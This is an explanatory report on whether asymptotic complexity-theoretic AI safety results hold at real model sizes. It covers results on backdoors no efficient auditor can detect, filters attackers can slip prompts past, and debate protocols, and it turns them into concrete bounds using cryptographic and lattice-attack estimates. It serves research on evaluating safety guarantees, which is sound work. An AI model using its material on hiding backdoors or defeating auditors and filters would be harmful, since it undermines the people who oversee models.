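# Do complexity-theoretic AI safety guarantees hold at real model sizes?

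## What an asymptotic guarantee says and what it leaves out

Computational complexity theory studies how the time, memory or communication needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. Most of its theorems are asymptotic guarantees, which hold for all sufficiently large values of a size parameter but leave the constants unspecified. Since the late 2010s, researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, have proved such theorems about AI models. But any actual model has a fixed number of parameters and a fixed context length, and anyone who attacks it has a finite budget. The proof of an asymptotic theorem rarely shows what the theorem implies for that model.

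The theorems come in three families. Research on backdoors shows that whoever trains a model can plant a mechanism that changes the model's output on specially prepared inputs, and can hide it from every efficient auditor. Research on filters shows that a screening program that uses much less compute than the model behind it must let some harmful prompts through, because an attacker can disguise a prompt so that only the larger model has time to unscramble it. Research on debate and interactive proofs is more hopeful and aims to let a weak judge, often a person, check the claims of much stronger models by making the models argue under fixed rules.

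*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows why safety researchers borrow this language. Many plans for training safe AI rely on people or weaker systems to supervise stronger ones. AISI wants to know when such arrangements have desirable equilibria, when they are provably impossible, and how large their errors can get. Complexity theorists have studied weak verifiers facing strong provers since the 1980s, so much of the mathematics already existed.

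### The vocabulary

Complexity theorists count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of the input size n in steps. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers qualifies, at about n^2 steps. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, traces the convention to Jack Edmonds, who in 1965 had an algorithm that paired up the points of a graph in about n^4 steps and wanted a word for what made it better than listing every possible pairing. Edmonds chose "good", but warned in the same paper that a rigid criterion could hinder useful algorithms that did not meet it. Richard Karp and others later settled on polynomial time anyway. Recht complains that n^1000 is also polynomial, although nobody could finish such a computation even at n = 2.

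Many of the alignment theorems reuse definitions from cryptography. Cryptographers express running times and success probabilities as functions of a security parameter, λ, which sets the key length; a cipher with 128-bit keys has λ = 128. A probability is negligible if, for every fixed power c, as λ grows it eventually drops below 1/λ^c and stays there. By this definition 2^-λ is negligible and 1/λ^100 is not, even though at λ = 128 the second is 2^-700, far smaller than 2^-128. "Negligible" describes how a probability behaves in the limit, so a negligible probability can still be larger than a non-negligible one at the sizes people use.

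An asymptotic guarantee holds only "eventually", meaning for large enough inputs, and this condition is easy to overlook. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. A well-known proof about randomised algorithms needs n^k · 2^-n to be less than 1, which fails for small n. People dismiss this problem on paper, but anyone who formalises the proof in the proof checker Lean has to treat short inputs separately. With k = 10, the inequality fails for every n from 2 to 58 (own arithmetic).

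A hardness assumption is an unproved statement that no efficient algorithm solves some problem. The most famous is P ≠ NP, which amounts to the claim that no polynomial-time algorithm decides satisfiability (SAT), the problem of whether a given logical formula can be made true by some choice of true and false for its variables. Theorists use such assumptions because they lack the tools to prove strong lower bounds, as Fortnow explained in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). Fortnow listed the strong exponential time hypothesis, a much stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, among those that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove soon, and it was disproved ten years later.

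A reduction from problem A to problem B turns any algorithm for B into one for A. If A is hard, B must be hard too, up to the overhead of the conversion, called the reduction loss. For example, a proof that a backdoor is undetectable might show how to turn any method for finding the backdoor into one for forging digital signatures. The reduction loss can be so large that the reduction gives no useful result. Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Subset Sum and the travelling salesman problem both reduce to SAT, but the reductions add so many variables that the faster SAT algorithm of October 2026 gives nothing new for either.

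Two sources of data are statistically indistinguishable if no test, even with unlimited computing time, can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. For example, one toss of a fair coin is statistically indistinguishable from one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + 2^-λ. Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage, even if a slower test could. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits that look random. Trying all 2^128 seeds would distinguish its output from truly random bits, and no known test does so with much less computation. Most backdoor theorems guarantee only that a backdoor is computationally hidden. The evidence is in the weights, and an auditor with enough computing power would find it.

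What the auditor can see also matters. With black-box access, the auditor can only query the model, as a customer does through a web interface. With white-box access, the auditor can also read its weights and code, just as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can.

### One guarantee in two forms

Take the claim that an auditor cannot detect a certain backdoor. The asymptotic form runs as follows: for every polynomial-time auditor there is a negligible function μ such that, for all sufficiently large λ, the auditor tells a backdoored model from a clean one with advantage at most μ(λ). The concrete form gives a pair of numbers (t, ε). For instance: at λ = 128, no auditor with running time t = 2^80 operations has advantage above ε = 2^-40. (The values are only for illustration.)

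The asymptotic form is of very little use to someone with a particular model. "Sufficiently large" may begin at λ = 10 or at λ = 10 billion. A function that equals 1 up to λ = 10,000 and 2^-λ above that is negligible by the definition, so the theorem is consistent with an auditor who succeeds every time at every key length in use today. The function μ may also differ from one auditor to the next, so no single bound covers every auditor with a given budget. At a fixed size, the restriction to polynomial time excludes no terminating procedure. When λ is 128, for example, even trying all 2^128 keys takes a constant number of steps. Nor can λ be looked up for a neural network, because whoever plants the backdoor chooses it, and that choice determines how many parameters the backdoor takes up.

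The pair (t, ε) fills these gaps and also specifies where the protection ends. A cluster that performs 10^18 operations a second completes 2^80 operations in 14 days (own arithmetic), so the guarantee does not cover an auditor prepared to run that cluster for a month.

### When the exponent and the running time disagree

An asymptotic result can change a lot in theory and almost nothing in practice. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n^2 steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis is that no algorithm takes n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0. Gasarch published an old list of reasons for believing this in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The first was that many people had tried to do better and failed, which Gasarch did not count as mathematical evidence.

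In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted the 3SUM hypothesis in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* with an algorithm that runs in time O(n^1.9992). Anthropic's model Claude had discovered the original version of the algorithm. The result also refuted many related conjectures. But for a list of 10^12 numbers, the textbook method needs 10^24 steps and the new algorithm about 9.8 × 10^23, a saving of about 2 per cent (own arithmetic, hidden constants set to one). The list would have to hold about 10^376 numbers for the new algorithm to halve the running time.

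The constants are also far above one, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams call them enormous. If the new algorithm's constant were just a thousand times that of the textbook method, it would be faster only above n = 10^3750. A speed-up by a factor of log₂ n, which is about 40 at n = 10^12, would be useful in practice but would not refute the hypothesis, because a logarithm grows more slowly than every fixed positive power of n.

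Researchers have since lowered the exponent. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, reached 1.965 with a randomised algorithm, and they mention a computer-checked entry near 1.921 on a public leaderboard. At n = 10^12, these exponents would mean speed-ups of roughly 2.6 and 9 times, again with constants set to one, though Chan and colleagues say their algorithm may not be very practical in its current form. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, aimed for simplicity instead and stated a bound of O(n^(2−δ)) for some constant δ > 0 that they did not calculate. Their bound is enough to refute the hypothesis but not to predict a running time for any list.

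The exponential time hypothesis was refuted the same month, and the gap there is much wider. It held that 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables per clause, takes at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables for some constant c > 0. The running time of OpenAI's refuting algorithm has an exponent of order n · log log n / √(log n). With constants set to one and logarithms taken to base 2, that exponent drops below n for good once n passes 65,536, and engineers' formulas often have more variables than that. But in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked through the algorithm's actual parameters and found that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. Setting the constants to one therefore gives only a rough first estimate, which can be wrong by any amount.

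The opposite mismatch, where a problem has only superpolynomial attacks but is still easy at the size in use, is more dangerous for people who rely on a guarantee. Trying every key of a λ-bit cipher takes 2^λ steps, which is exponential. At λ = 40 that is about 10^12 steps, and a processor that tests a billion keys a second finishes in 18 minutes. Similarly, a superpolynomial attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps is faster than a polynomial attack that takes n^10 steps for every n from 2 to 1,023 (own arithmetic in both cases).

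Nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT, yet engineers routinely solve large instances with a search method called conflict-driven clause learning. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new subexponential algorithm will ever beat that method, and adds that we are running out of real-world problems for which we would still need P = NP. P ≠ NP and related conjectures concern the worst input of each size, and the formulas that come up in chip design or scheduling are seldom the worst, which partly explains why engineers can solve them.

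### How guarantees fail and how impossibility theorems lose their force

Positive and negative results can fail in different ways when concrete numbers are put in. A positive guarantee, such as a theorem that a debate protocol leads the judge to the right answer, fails if its bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules out nothing at the size in question. Suppose a proof shows that the judge's chance of error is at most 10^-5 times the number of steps in the argument. For an argument of a million steps, the bound is 10, which is vacuous because no probability can exceed 1. The judge may still do well, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

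A guarantee can also be unusable in practice because the honest parties don't have enough compute to do their part. In prover-estimator debate, one model makes claims and another assigns probabilities to them. The proof that a suitable estimator exists depends on an exponential-time algorithm. AISI thinks exponential time is probably necessary and invites researchers to prove it or find a counterexample.

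An impossibility theorem usually establishes that something exists, such as a backdoored model that no efficient auditor can expose. If no one has the computing resources to build such a model, the theorem remains true but a defender can mostly ignore it. AISI lists a question of this type as open. Because most encryption techniques need large circuits, it asks whether the known results on the hardness of detecting backdoors would change for models that consist of a small circuit on top of heuristic functions.

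Refuting a hardness assumption, by contrast, may not help the defender immediately. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that after the refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis, there is still no truly subquadratic algorithm for finding three points on a line among n points in the plane. The refutation removed only the argument that no such algorithm could exist. Similarly, if the assumption behind a backdoor theorem proved false, an auditor could hope for a detection method but would still not have one.

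An impossibility theorem matters at a given model size only if some value of λ is small enough for the attacker to build the backdoor and large enough to stop the auditor. Suppose two backdoor constructions satisfy the same asymptotic theorem, one using λ^4 parameters and the other λ^6, and the auditor's best attack on either is to try all 2^λ keys. At λ = 128, the λ^4 construction needs about 270 million parameters and fits in a model of 70 billion, but the λ^6 construction needs 4.4 trillion. To fit the λ^6 construction into the same model, the attacker must reduce λ to 64, and a cluster that tests 10^18 keys a second can then try all 2^64 keys in 18 seconds (own arithmetic, hidden constants set to one).

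## How to turn an asymptotic theorem into a bound with numbers

Cryptographers ran into this problem before alignment researchers did, because a cipher needs a key of a specific length, but most of their early theorems showed only that there was a polynomial-time reduction from a hard problem to the scheme. In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (2000), the full version of a 1997 paper, Bellare, Desai and colleagues likened this to asking only whether a problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, which leaves out most of what people want to know about algorithms. They used a method that Mihir Bellare, Joe Kilian and Phillip Rogaway had introduced in 1994. It replaces "efficient" attackers and "negligible" success with an advantage function, which gives the greatest advantage that any attacker can achieve with stated resources.

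Bellare and colleagues also set separate limits on computing time and queries. Earlier authors had not separated them, since an attacker who runs for t steps cannot make more than t queries. But attackers can compute on their own, while they need the victim to answer each query. Similarly, someone probing a model through a web interface may hit the provider's usage limits long before running out of computing time.

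Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, describe the standard argument that grew out of this work. In their example, an attacker with 2^100 bit operations and 2^50 blocks of message tries to break a method for authenticating messages with the cipher AES. The argument starts with a definition of what counts as breaking the method. A theorem then shows that the attacker's advantage is at most the advantage against AES itself plus the square of the number of blocks divided by 2^127. The second term is 2^-27 here. Finally, a conjecture based on years of failed attacks puts the advantage against AES at no more than 2^-21, so the sum is below 2^-20. They note that even this theorem, as first published, left a constant in the running time unspecified, so strictly speaking it implied nothing about any particular numbers.

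### The seven steps

To get a bound with numbers from a result about AI models, we need the same definition, theorem and conjecture, and we also need to check whether the result describes the model in question.

1. Read the quantifiers. "Every model has a backdoored copy that no auditor can recognise" concerns anyone who downloads a model. "Some model has a backdoor that no auditor can find" may concern only a network that nobody would train. Summaries of a theorem often blur the two.

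2. Fix who has which access: what each party can read, query and change. The system in the proof must also be the system in use. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, recount how Lindell proved in 2009 that a pairing protocol in Bluetooth was secure. In the proof, the devices authenticate both coordinates of the public keys they exchange, but real devices authenticated only one. Nine years later Biham and Neumann published an attack that changed the other coordinate and worked on every implementation.

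3. Tie the security parameter λ to something measurable, such as input bits, parameters, context length or the number of queries. It is tempting to let λ stand for the size of the model, since both are large. But a model with 70 billion parameters has room for the λ^4 backdoor described earlier only up to λ = 514 (own arithmetic). The input may set a lower limit, for example if the attacker has to fit a λ-bit signature into a short prompt.

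4. Follow the proof and write down its reduction loss. The theorem's statement usually hides the loss in the word "polynomial". Suppose an attack takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the reduction turns it into an algorithm for the hard problem that takes time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′. Koblitz and Menezes define the tightness gap as T′ε/(Tε′). A reduction is tight if the gap is small and loose if it is large. Memory needs its own entry. As Auerbach et al. (2017), in *Memory-Tight Reductions*, observed, a reduction that is tight in time and probability can still need far more memory than the attack did. That weakens the guarantee if the hard problem gets easier with more memory.

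5. Put in numbers for t and ε, in that order. Start with the attacker's time, add the time that the reduction itself takes, and ask how well the best known attack on the assumption does in the total. (Estimates for particular assumptions are a subject of their own.) People often put in 2^-λ for ε whatever the value of t. But an attacker who can try 2^80 keys finds a 128-bit key with probability 2^-48.

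6. Compute what the honest parties must spend. In an impossibility theorem, the "honest" party is whoever carries out the construction, even if that person is planting a backdoor. The cost depends on step 4, because a larger λ can make up for a loose reduction. Bellare and colleagues remark that one pays for an inefficient reduction either in assurance or in running time.

7. Give one of four verdicts. The theorem *holds at deployed sizes* if the bound excludes something that matters and the honest parties can afford their part with the model as it is. It *holds only for a changed design* if that takes a longer key, say, or a cap on queries. The verdict is *vacuous bound* if the bound excludes nothing and no affordable change would help. If the proof leaves out a constant or an exponent, as Karingula and Lovett's does for 3SUM, the bound *cannot yet be computed*. This last verdict is neither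 good news nor bad, and someone can often change it by going through the proof again.

Koblitz and Menezes give an example of skipping from step 3 to step 7. The Blum-Blum-Shub generator produces pseudorandom bits by repeatedly squaring a number modulo a large number n. An asymptotic theorem shows that it is safe to take on the order of log log n bits from each squaring. Some authors read this as 9 bits when n has 768 bits, because log₂ log₂ n is then about 9.6. When Koblitz and Menezes put the same values into one of the best concrete versions of the theorem, the limit on the attacker's running time came out as a huge negative number, so the theorem guaranteed no security at that size.

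### A worked example

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and use random numbers to choose it. Suppose a company replaces the true random numbers with pseudorandom ones. For every token it draws a fresh secret seed, and a generator stretches the seed into as many bits as the choice needs. An asymptotic theorem guarantees that no efficient customer can tell the difference. (The company is imaginary, and the figures are own arithmetic with hidden constants set to one.)

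The theorem covers every model and every efficient customer (step 1). Customers can only query the model, and they see neither the seeds nor the random numbers (step 2). The security parameter λ is the length of a seed in bits, but the number of tokens a customer can collect also matters (step 3). A generous ceiling is 2^60 tokens, from 2^40 responses (about a trillion) of 2^20 tokens each (about a million).

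The proof replaces one token at a time, a method called a hybrid argument (step 4). Picture 2^60 + 1 versions of the company's output. Version 0 uses only true random numbers, version i uses pseudorandom numbers for the first i tokens, and the last version uses them throughout. Let p_i be the probability that the customer's test answers "pseudorandom" when run on version i, and let N = 2^60. The customer's advantage is the difference between the two ends, which equals the sum of the differences between neighbours:

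p_N − p_0 = (p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_N − p_(N−1))

Neighbouring versions differ in the random numbers used for a single token. If no test can distinguish one output of the generator from true randomness with advantage above ε, then each term in the sum is at most ε, and the customer's advantage is at most 2^60 · ε.

We can also write the same argument as a reduction. To test whether a string of bits came from the generator, we pick one of the 2^60 positions at random and use the string to choose the token there. We produce the earlier tokens with the generator and the later ones with true random numbers, then run the customer's test on the result. This procedure's advantage is the customer's advantage divided by 2^60, so the reduction loss is 2^60. In the same way, Bellare and colleagues turned attacks on many encrypted messages into attacks on a single message, with a loss equal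 to the number of messages.

With a step advantage ε of 2^-128, the customer's advantage is at most 2^-68, or about one in 3 × 10^20. If ε is 2^-40, the bound is 2^20, which rules nothing out because an advantage can't exceed 1.

The step advantage to use depends on the running time (step 5). Suppose the customer can perform 2^80 operations. The reduction also has to run the model to produce all the other tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 2^37, so 2^60 tokens take 2^97 operations. The generator therefore has to withstand an attack of 2^97 operations, even though the customer can perform only 2^80. If the best attack is to try seeds at one operation each, the bounds are as follows.

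| Tokens collected | Seed length | Operations to withstand | Step advantage | Bound on the customer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^60 | 128 bits | 2^97 | 2^-31 | 2^29 (vacuous) |
| 2^60 | 256 bits | 2^97 | 2^-159 | 2^-99 |
| 2^30 | 128 bits | 2^80 | 2^-48 | 2^-18 |

Longer seeds add almost nothing to the 2^37 operations that each token already takes (step 6). For a company that now uses 128-bit seeds, the guarantee holds only if it changes its design (step 7). The company could switch to 256-bit seeds, or it could stop any customer, or group of customers who pool their records, from collecting more than 2^30 tokens.

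### Loose reductions and the dispute over them

A customer almost certainly could not detect the 128-bit seeds, despite the bound of 2^29. That bound is vacuous, which means only that the proof fails to show that the scheme is safe, not that anyone knows how to break it. The proof assumes a tester who sees everything the generator makes from a seed, but the customer sees only the token that the company chose with it. If the vocabulary has 2^17 tokens, an average of about 2^111 of the 2^128 seeds lead to each token (own arithmetic). A customer who tries seeds one by one therefore cannot recognise the right one, and the next token comes from a new seed.

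Sometimes a better proof improves the bound without changing the scheme. Koblitz and Menezes describe a signature scheme based on RSA whose first security proof multiplied the attacker's running time by the number of hashes the attacker computes. Coron later replaced this factor with the number of signatures the attacker requests. For an attacker with 2^60 hashes and 2^30 signatures, the new factor is 2^30 times smaller (own arithmetic).

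In other cases the loss is real. Bellare and colleagues built an artificial encryption scheme to show that no proof can remove the hybrid argument's loss in general. The scheme sends each of q messages unencrypted with probability 1/q. An attacker who can use all q messages sees at least one unencrypted with probability about 0.632, but an attacker limited to one message gains an advantage of only about 1/q. The loss can also be real in practical schemes. *Another Look at Tightness* (Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar, 2011) studied a proof that extends the security of a message authentication scheme from one user to many. The proof's loss equals the number of users, and an attack that needs to break only one of n users is n times faster than the best generic attack on a single user.

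A vacuous bound is evidence of a real weakness when a known attack matches it. For cipher block chaining, a common way to encrypt long messages, Bellare and colleagues proved a bound with a term of about s²/2^b, where s is the number of blocks and b is the number of bits in each block. They also gave an attack that nearly achieves that bound. With the old cipher DES, which has 64-bit blocks, the term reaches 1 after 2^32 blocks, or 34 gigabytes (own arithmetic).

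Cryptographers have argued for two decades about how much a loose reduction is worth. Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, held that mathematics' theorem-and-proof style has limited relevance to cryptography and often produces misleading papers. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, replied that this was "utterly wrong", because intuition is unreliable when adversaries will do what the designer did not expect. But Goldreich also called the polynomial-time convention inessential to the theory. Goldreich thought explicit resource bounds would be more accurate, though more cumbersome, and regretted that theorists often ignore a reduction's overhead.

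The dispute resumed in 2007 after Koblitz criticised the field in the *Notices of the AMS*. In *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, Ivan Damgård agreed that a loose reduction does not help anyone choose a key size, but denied that it shows a need for longer keys, since a tight proof may exist that nobody has found. He also thought that loose reductions have a practical use. Bleichenbacher had broken an older standard for RSA encryption by exploiting a design flaw, without solving the RSA problem. A reduction from the RSA problem, even a loose one, would have ruled out efficient attacks of this kind.

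That is a fair defence of loose reductions as a check on a design, but it gives no number. Koblitz and Menezes have examples of people who used such reductions as if they gave one. One example is the signature scheme MQDSS. Its designers had an asymptotic reduction and chose the parameters from the best attacks on the underlying problem, aiming for 128 bits of security. In 2019 Kales and Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in 2^95 operations. Their attack takes exponential time, so it does not contradict the asymptotic theorem.

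Another example is a theorem by Regev that supports much of lattice-based cryptography by connecting average instances of the problem behind the ciphers to the hardest instances of an older lattice problem. For one reasonable choice of parameters, Koblitz, Menezes and their co-authors found a tightness gap of 2^504. At those parameters, the theorem does not support the ciphers' security, though few people take this as a sign that the ciphers are weak.

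Koblitz and Menezes argue that a large gap can mean that a tighter proof exists, that a tight proof needs stronger assumptions, that no tight proof exists but other arguments make the scheme's security believable, or that there is an undiscovered attack. They would not dismiss a gap as minor until someone has ruled out an attack. Someone who gets a vacuous bound in step 7 can at least look for one. If the loss came from the number of tokens, for example, they can check whether an attacker gains anything by collecting more tokens.

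### Attackers who get their precomputation free

Concrete security is also flawed, because its advantage function takes the maximum over all attack programs that run within the time limit, including ones nobody could ever find. Complexity theorists call an attacker non-uniform if, for each input size, it can use a string of advice that it did not have to compute.

Bernstein and Lange worked out the effect on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. The usual way to find a secret key is to take pseudorandom walks over the points of the curve until two of them meet, which takes about 2^128 steps. Someone who had already spent about 2^170 steps on walks and stored about 2^86 of their end points could break a new key in about 2^86 steps, because a fresh walk would soon run into a stored one. The standard definition counts only those last 2^86 steps, so it makes the common claim that P-256 has 128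 bits of security false. Nobody using the curve is in danger, though, because the preparation takes far more steps than the ordinary attack.

Such attacks can also invalidate a calculation that mixes attackers with and without advice. In 2006 Bellare published a proof about NMAC, a close relative of the standard message-authentication method HMAC. The reduction used the pair of messages that maximises a certain probability. Nobody knows how to find that pair, so the reduction has to be given it as advice. But when Bellare put in numbers, the best attack considered was guessing the key, which needs no advice. This gave security up to about 2^60 queries with the hash function SHA-1. Koblitz and Menezes repeated the calculation with an attack that uses advice, and the guarantee fell to 2^30 queries.

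Bellare replied that concrete security is inherently non-uniform and that everyone in the field knew this. Many cryptographers think non-uniformity makes their theorems stronger, because the theorems cover more attackers. Koblitz and Menezes object that it also makes the assumption stronger. The assumption becomes that no attack exists even with advice, and cryptanalysts cannot test that by trying to find attacks.

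The company with the 256-bit seeds has the same problem. Bernstein and Lange estimate that an attack on a cipher with a K-bit key can succeed with probability p in about 2^(2K/3) · p operations, not counting precomputation, if p is above 2^(−K/3). If this also holds for the company's generator, 2^97 operations give a step advantage of about 2^-74 instead of 2^-159. The bound on the customer's advantage then rises from 2^-99 to about 2^-14, or one in 13,000 (own arithmetic).

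Bernstein and Lange recommend two repairs. One is to measure an attack by the area of the chips it needs multiplied by its running time. This counts the area needed to store a huge table, and the figure for P-256 returns to about 2^128. The other is to require in the definition that someone be able to construct the attack. They advise against returning to uniform algorithms, which have to work for a whole family of key sizes, because such a definition does not apply to a single cipher such as AES. A trained model with fixed weights is likewise a single object. Anyone filling in step 5 for such a model should check which attackers the theorem allows and, if they are non-uniform, take ε from the best attack when precomputation is not counted.

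## How to estimate the hardness of the assumption and the attacker's budget

Nobody can prove that breaking a cipher takes 2^128 steps, so cryptographers estimate hardness from the best known attack. They estimate how much computation the attack would need at the proposed size, then add a margin for undiscovered attacks. This is easy for the cipher AES with a 128-bit key. The attacker tries 2^128 keys at about 2^15 logic gates each, or 2^143 gates in all, and that estimate has hardly changed in 25 years. Hardness is more difficult to estimate for learning with errors (LWE), which underlies many newer encryption schemes and several theorems about hidden backdoors.

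### Learning with errors, from parameters to bits

Solving an LWE problem means recovering a secret list of n whole numbers from noisy equations. Each equation gives n random coefficients and the sum of the secret numbers weighted by those coefficients, plus a small random error, with everything reduced modulo q. School algebra would recover the secret if there were no errors, but each step of the elimination adds errors together until they hide the answer. The difficulty depends on the dimension n, the modulus q and the standard deviation σ of the errors.

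ML-KEM-512 is the smallest version of the US government's standard for agreeing on keys that a quantum computer should not be able to break. It has n = 512 and q = 3329, and the secret numbers and errors lie between −3 and 3, with σ = 1.22. A public key supplies 512 equations. These have extra algebraic structure, but *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks essentially ignore it.

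The standard attack searches for a short vector in a lattice, which is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. The attacker uses m of the equations to build a lattice of dimension d = n + m + 1. It contains one unusually short vector, made up of the secret, the errors and a 1, so finding that vector reveals the secret.

To look for it, the attacker runs a lattice reduction algorithm called BKZ. BKZ shortens the basis by repeatedly finding the shortest vector within a block of β basis vectors. A larger block size β gives a better basis, but the cost grows exponentially with β, so the attacker wants the smallest β that works. A number δ measures the quality of the basis:

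δ = ((πβ)^(1/β) · β / (2πe))^(1/(2(β−1)))

The attack should succeed when

σ√β ≤ δ^(2β−d) · q^(m/d)

The left side is the length of the part of the secret vector in the last block. The right side is the length of the shortest vector we would expect there if the lattice contained no secret vector. When the left side is smaller, the secret vector is short enough to detect.

With m = 485 equations, d is 998. At β = 405, the left side is 24.65 and the right side is 24.55, so the attack just fails. At β = 406, the left side is 24.68 and the right side is 24.77, so the attack succeeds. These figures are my own arithmetic.

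The best known algorithms for a single block, called sieves, take 2^(0.292β + o(β)) steps. The o(β) stands for terms that grow more slowly than β, so the formula is itself asymptotic. The simplest convention sets those terms to zero and counts only one block, which gives 2^118.6 steps. The lattice estimator, a free program that Martin Albrecht and others maintain, searches over m, β and several kinds of attack. Its rough mode also gives 2^118.6. Its default mode models the work inside the sieve and the repeated calls to it, and gives 2^143.8 for the same attack. The two estimates differ by 25 bits only because they model the attack's running time differently, so two papers can report very different security for identical parameters.

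ML-KEM-512 is meant to be as hard to break as AES-128. Breaking it takes an estimated 2^143.8 operations, against 2^143 for AES-128, which leaves almost no margin for better attacks. People who want more margin use the larger versions of ML-KEM.

An estimator also covers only the attacks that someone has programmed into it. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT mostly wrote at Smart's prompting, derives an attack that does not use BKZ. It applies the method behind the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis to structured LWE, starting with secrets made of zeros and ones. For n = 512, one sample and errors that take two values, the formula gives about 2^472 steps with the constants set to one, against 2^512 for trying every secret (own arithmetic). The attack would actually take more steps, because the underlying algorithm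 is only an exhaustive search until inputs are enormous, as Szeider calculated. Smart's text accordingly gives no size at which the attack would overtake lattice reduction.

### How much an attacker can spend

The table lists some budgets in powers of two, calculated for this report from round figures. It assumes a chip that performs 10^15 arithmetic operations a second and a Bitcoin network that computes 10^21 hashes a second, roughly the rate it reached in 2025. It converts both to logic gates, at 2^10 gates per arithmetic operation and 2^18 per Bitcoin hash.

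| Budget | Operations | Logic gates |
|---|---|---|
| One AI chip for a day | 2^66 | 2^76 |
| A rented cluster of 1,000 chips for a month | 2^81 | 2^91 |
| A frontier training run of 10^27 operations | 2^90 | 2^100 |
| A year of Bitcoin mining | 2^95 hashes | 2^113 |

The comparison depends heavily on the unit. A year of Bitcoin mining is only 5 bits above the training run in operations, but 13 bits above it in gates. Mining chips can only compute hashes, so the last row shows how much hardware people are willing to pay for, not a budget anyone could redirect. Budgets also grow, and one that quadruples every year gains 20 bits in a decade.

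Memory often limits an attacker more than the number of operations does. The sieve in the ML-KEM-512 attack must store about 2^(0.2075β) vectors, or 2^84 at β = 406 (this report's calculation, with lower-order terms set to zero). Even at one byte per vector, they would not fit in all the world's storage. Other sieves use less memory but take longer, so a fair estimate gives both time and memory.

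Queries are scarcer than either. A customer allowed 1,000 requests a minute can send about 2^29 in a year, whereas an auditor with the weights has no such limit.

Sequential time is the hardest resource for an attacker to increase. A processor that takes a billion steps per second completes about 2^55 in a year, and adding processors helps only if the work can be split among them. Trying keys can be split perfectly, but many quantum algorithms are hard to split efficiently. When NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, set the criteria for its new standards, it estimated that a quantum computer might perform about 2^40 gates in sequence in a year.

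### Assumptions that have no estimator

Several alignment theorems rest on problems for which nobody maintains a tool like the lattice estimator.

Continuous LWE uses real numbers instead of whole numbers. The solver gets random points from a Gaussian distribution and has to detect that they bunch into evenly spaced layers along one secret direction. Theorists have reduced ordinary LWE to this problem, so one can start from an LWE estimate and subtract the reduction loss, but one first has to calculate that loss for the parameters in use. If the noise is so small that the layers are exponentially thin, lattice reduction finds the direction in polynomial time.

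In sparse PCA, the data vary slightly more along one secret direction than along the others, and that direction involves only a few of the coordinates. Much of the evidence that finding that direction is hard comes from reductions from planted clique. In planted clique, the solver must find k points that have all been joined to each other in a random graph of n points, where every other pair is joined with probability 1/2.

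Some watermarks for AI text rely on sparse parity with noise, the problem of finding a small set of secret positions in a string of bits. The bits at those positions add up to an even number more often than by chance. With 14 secret positions among 16,384, there are about 2^160 sets to try. If there is little noise, an attacker can instead tabulate sets of seven and look for two that match, using about 2^86 steps and as many table entries (own arithmetic).

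All four are average-case problems, so they have to be hard on random instances, not just the worst ones. Theorists support such assumptions by proving that particular classes of algorithm fail, such as those that compute only low-degree polynomials of the data. These proofs show where a problem probably becomes hard as n grows, but they don't give a running time for an attacker who uses some other method.

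Planted clique also has a quasi-polynomial attack, meaning its running time is n raised to a power of log n. A random graph has no clique much larger than 2 · log₂ n, so an attacker who builds cliques one vertex at a time will eventually find one too large to have arisen by chance. The leading term of the running time is n^((log₂ n)/2), which is 2^128 at n = 65,536 and looks secure.

But the lower-order terms are large. A random graph of that size contains only about 2^99 cliques, so the search is 29 bits easier than the leading term suggests. The size of the planted clique matters even more. Efficient methods find cliques of around √n points, here 256. If the planted clique has 128 points, the attacker can guess two of them and keep only the points joined to both. This leaves about 16,384 points, and an efficient method now works because the square root of 16,384 is 128. A correct guess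 takes about 2^17 tries, and the whole attack takes about 2^51 operations, which one AI chip performs in seconds (my own arithmetic, with hidden constants set to one).

Quasi-polynomial attacks also mean that increasing security requires a much larger problem. A cipher goes from 128 to 256 bits of security when its key length doubles. For the same increase, going by the leading term alone, a planted clique graph must grow from 65,536 to 6.5 million points, and its description from 268 megabytes to about 2.6 terabytes (own arithmetic).

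### How estimates moved in 2026

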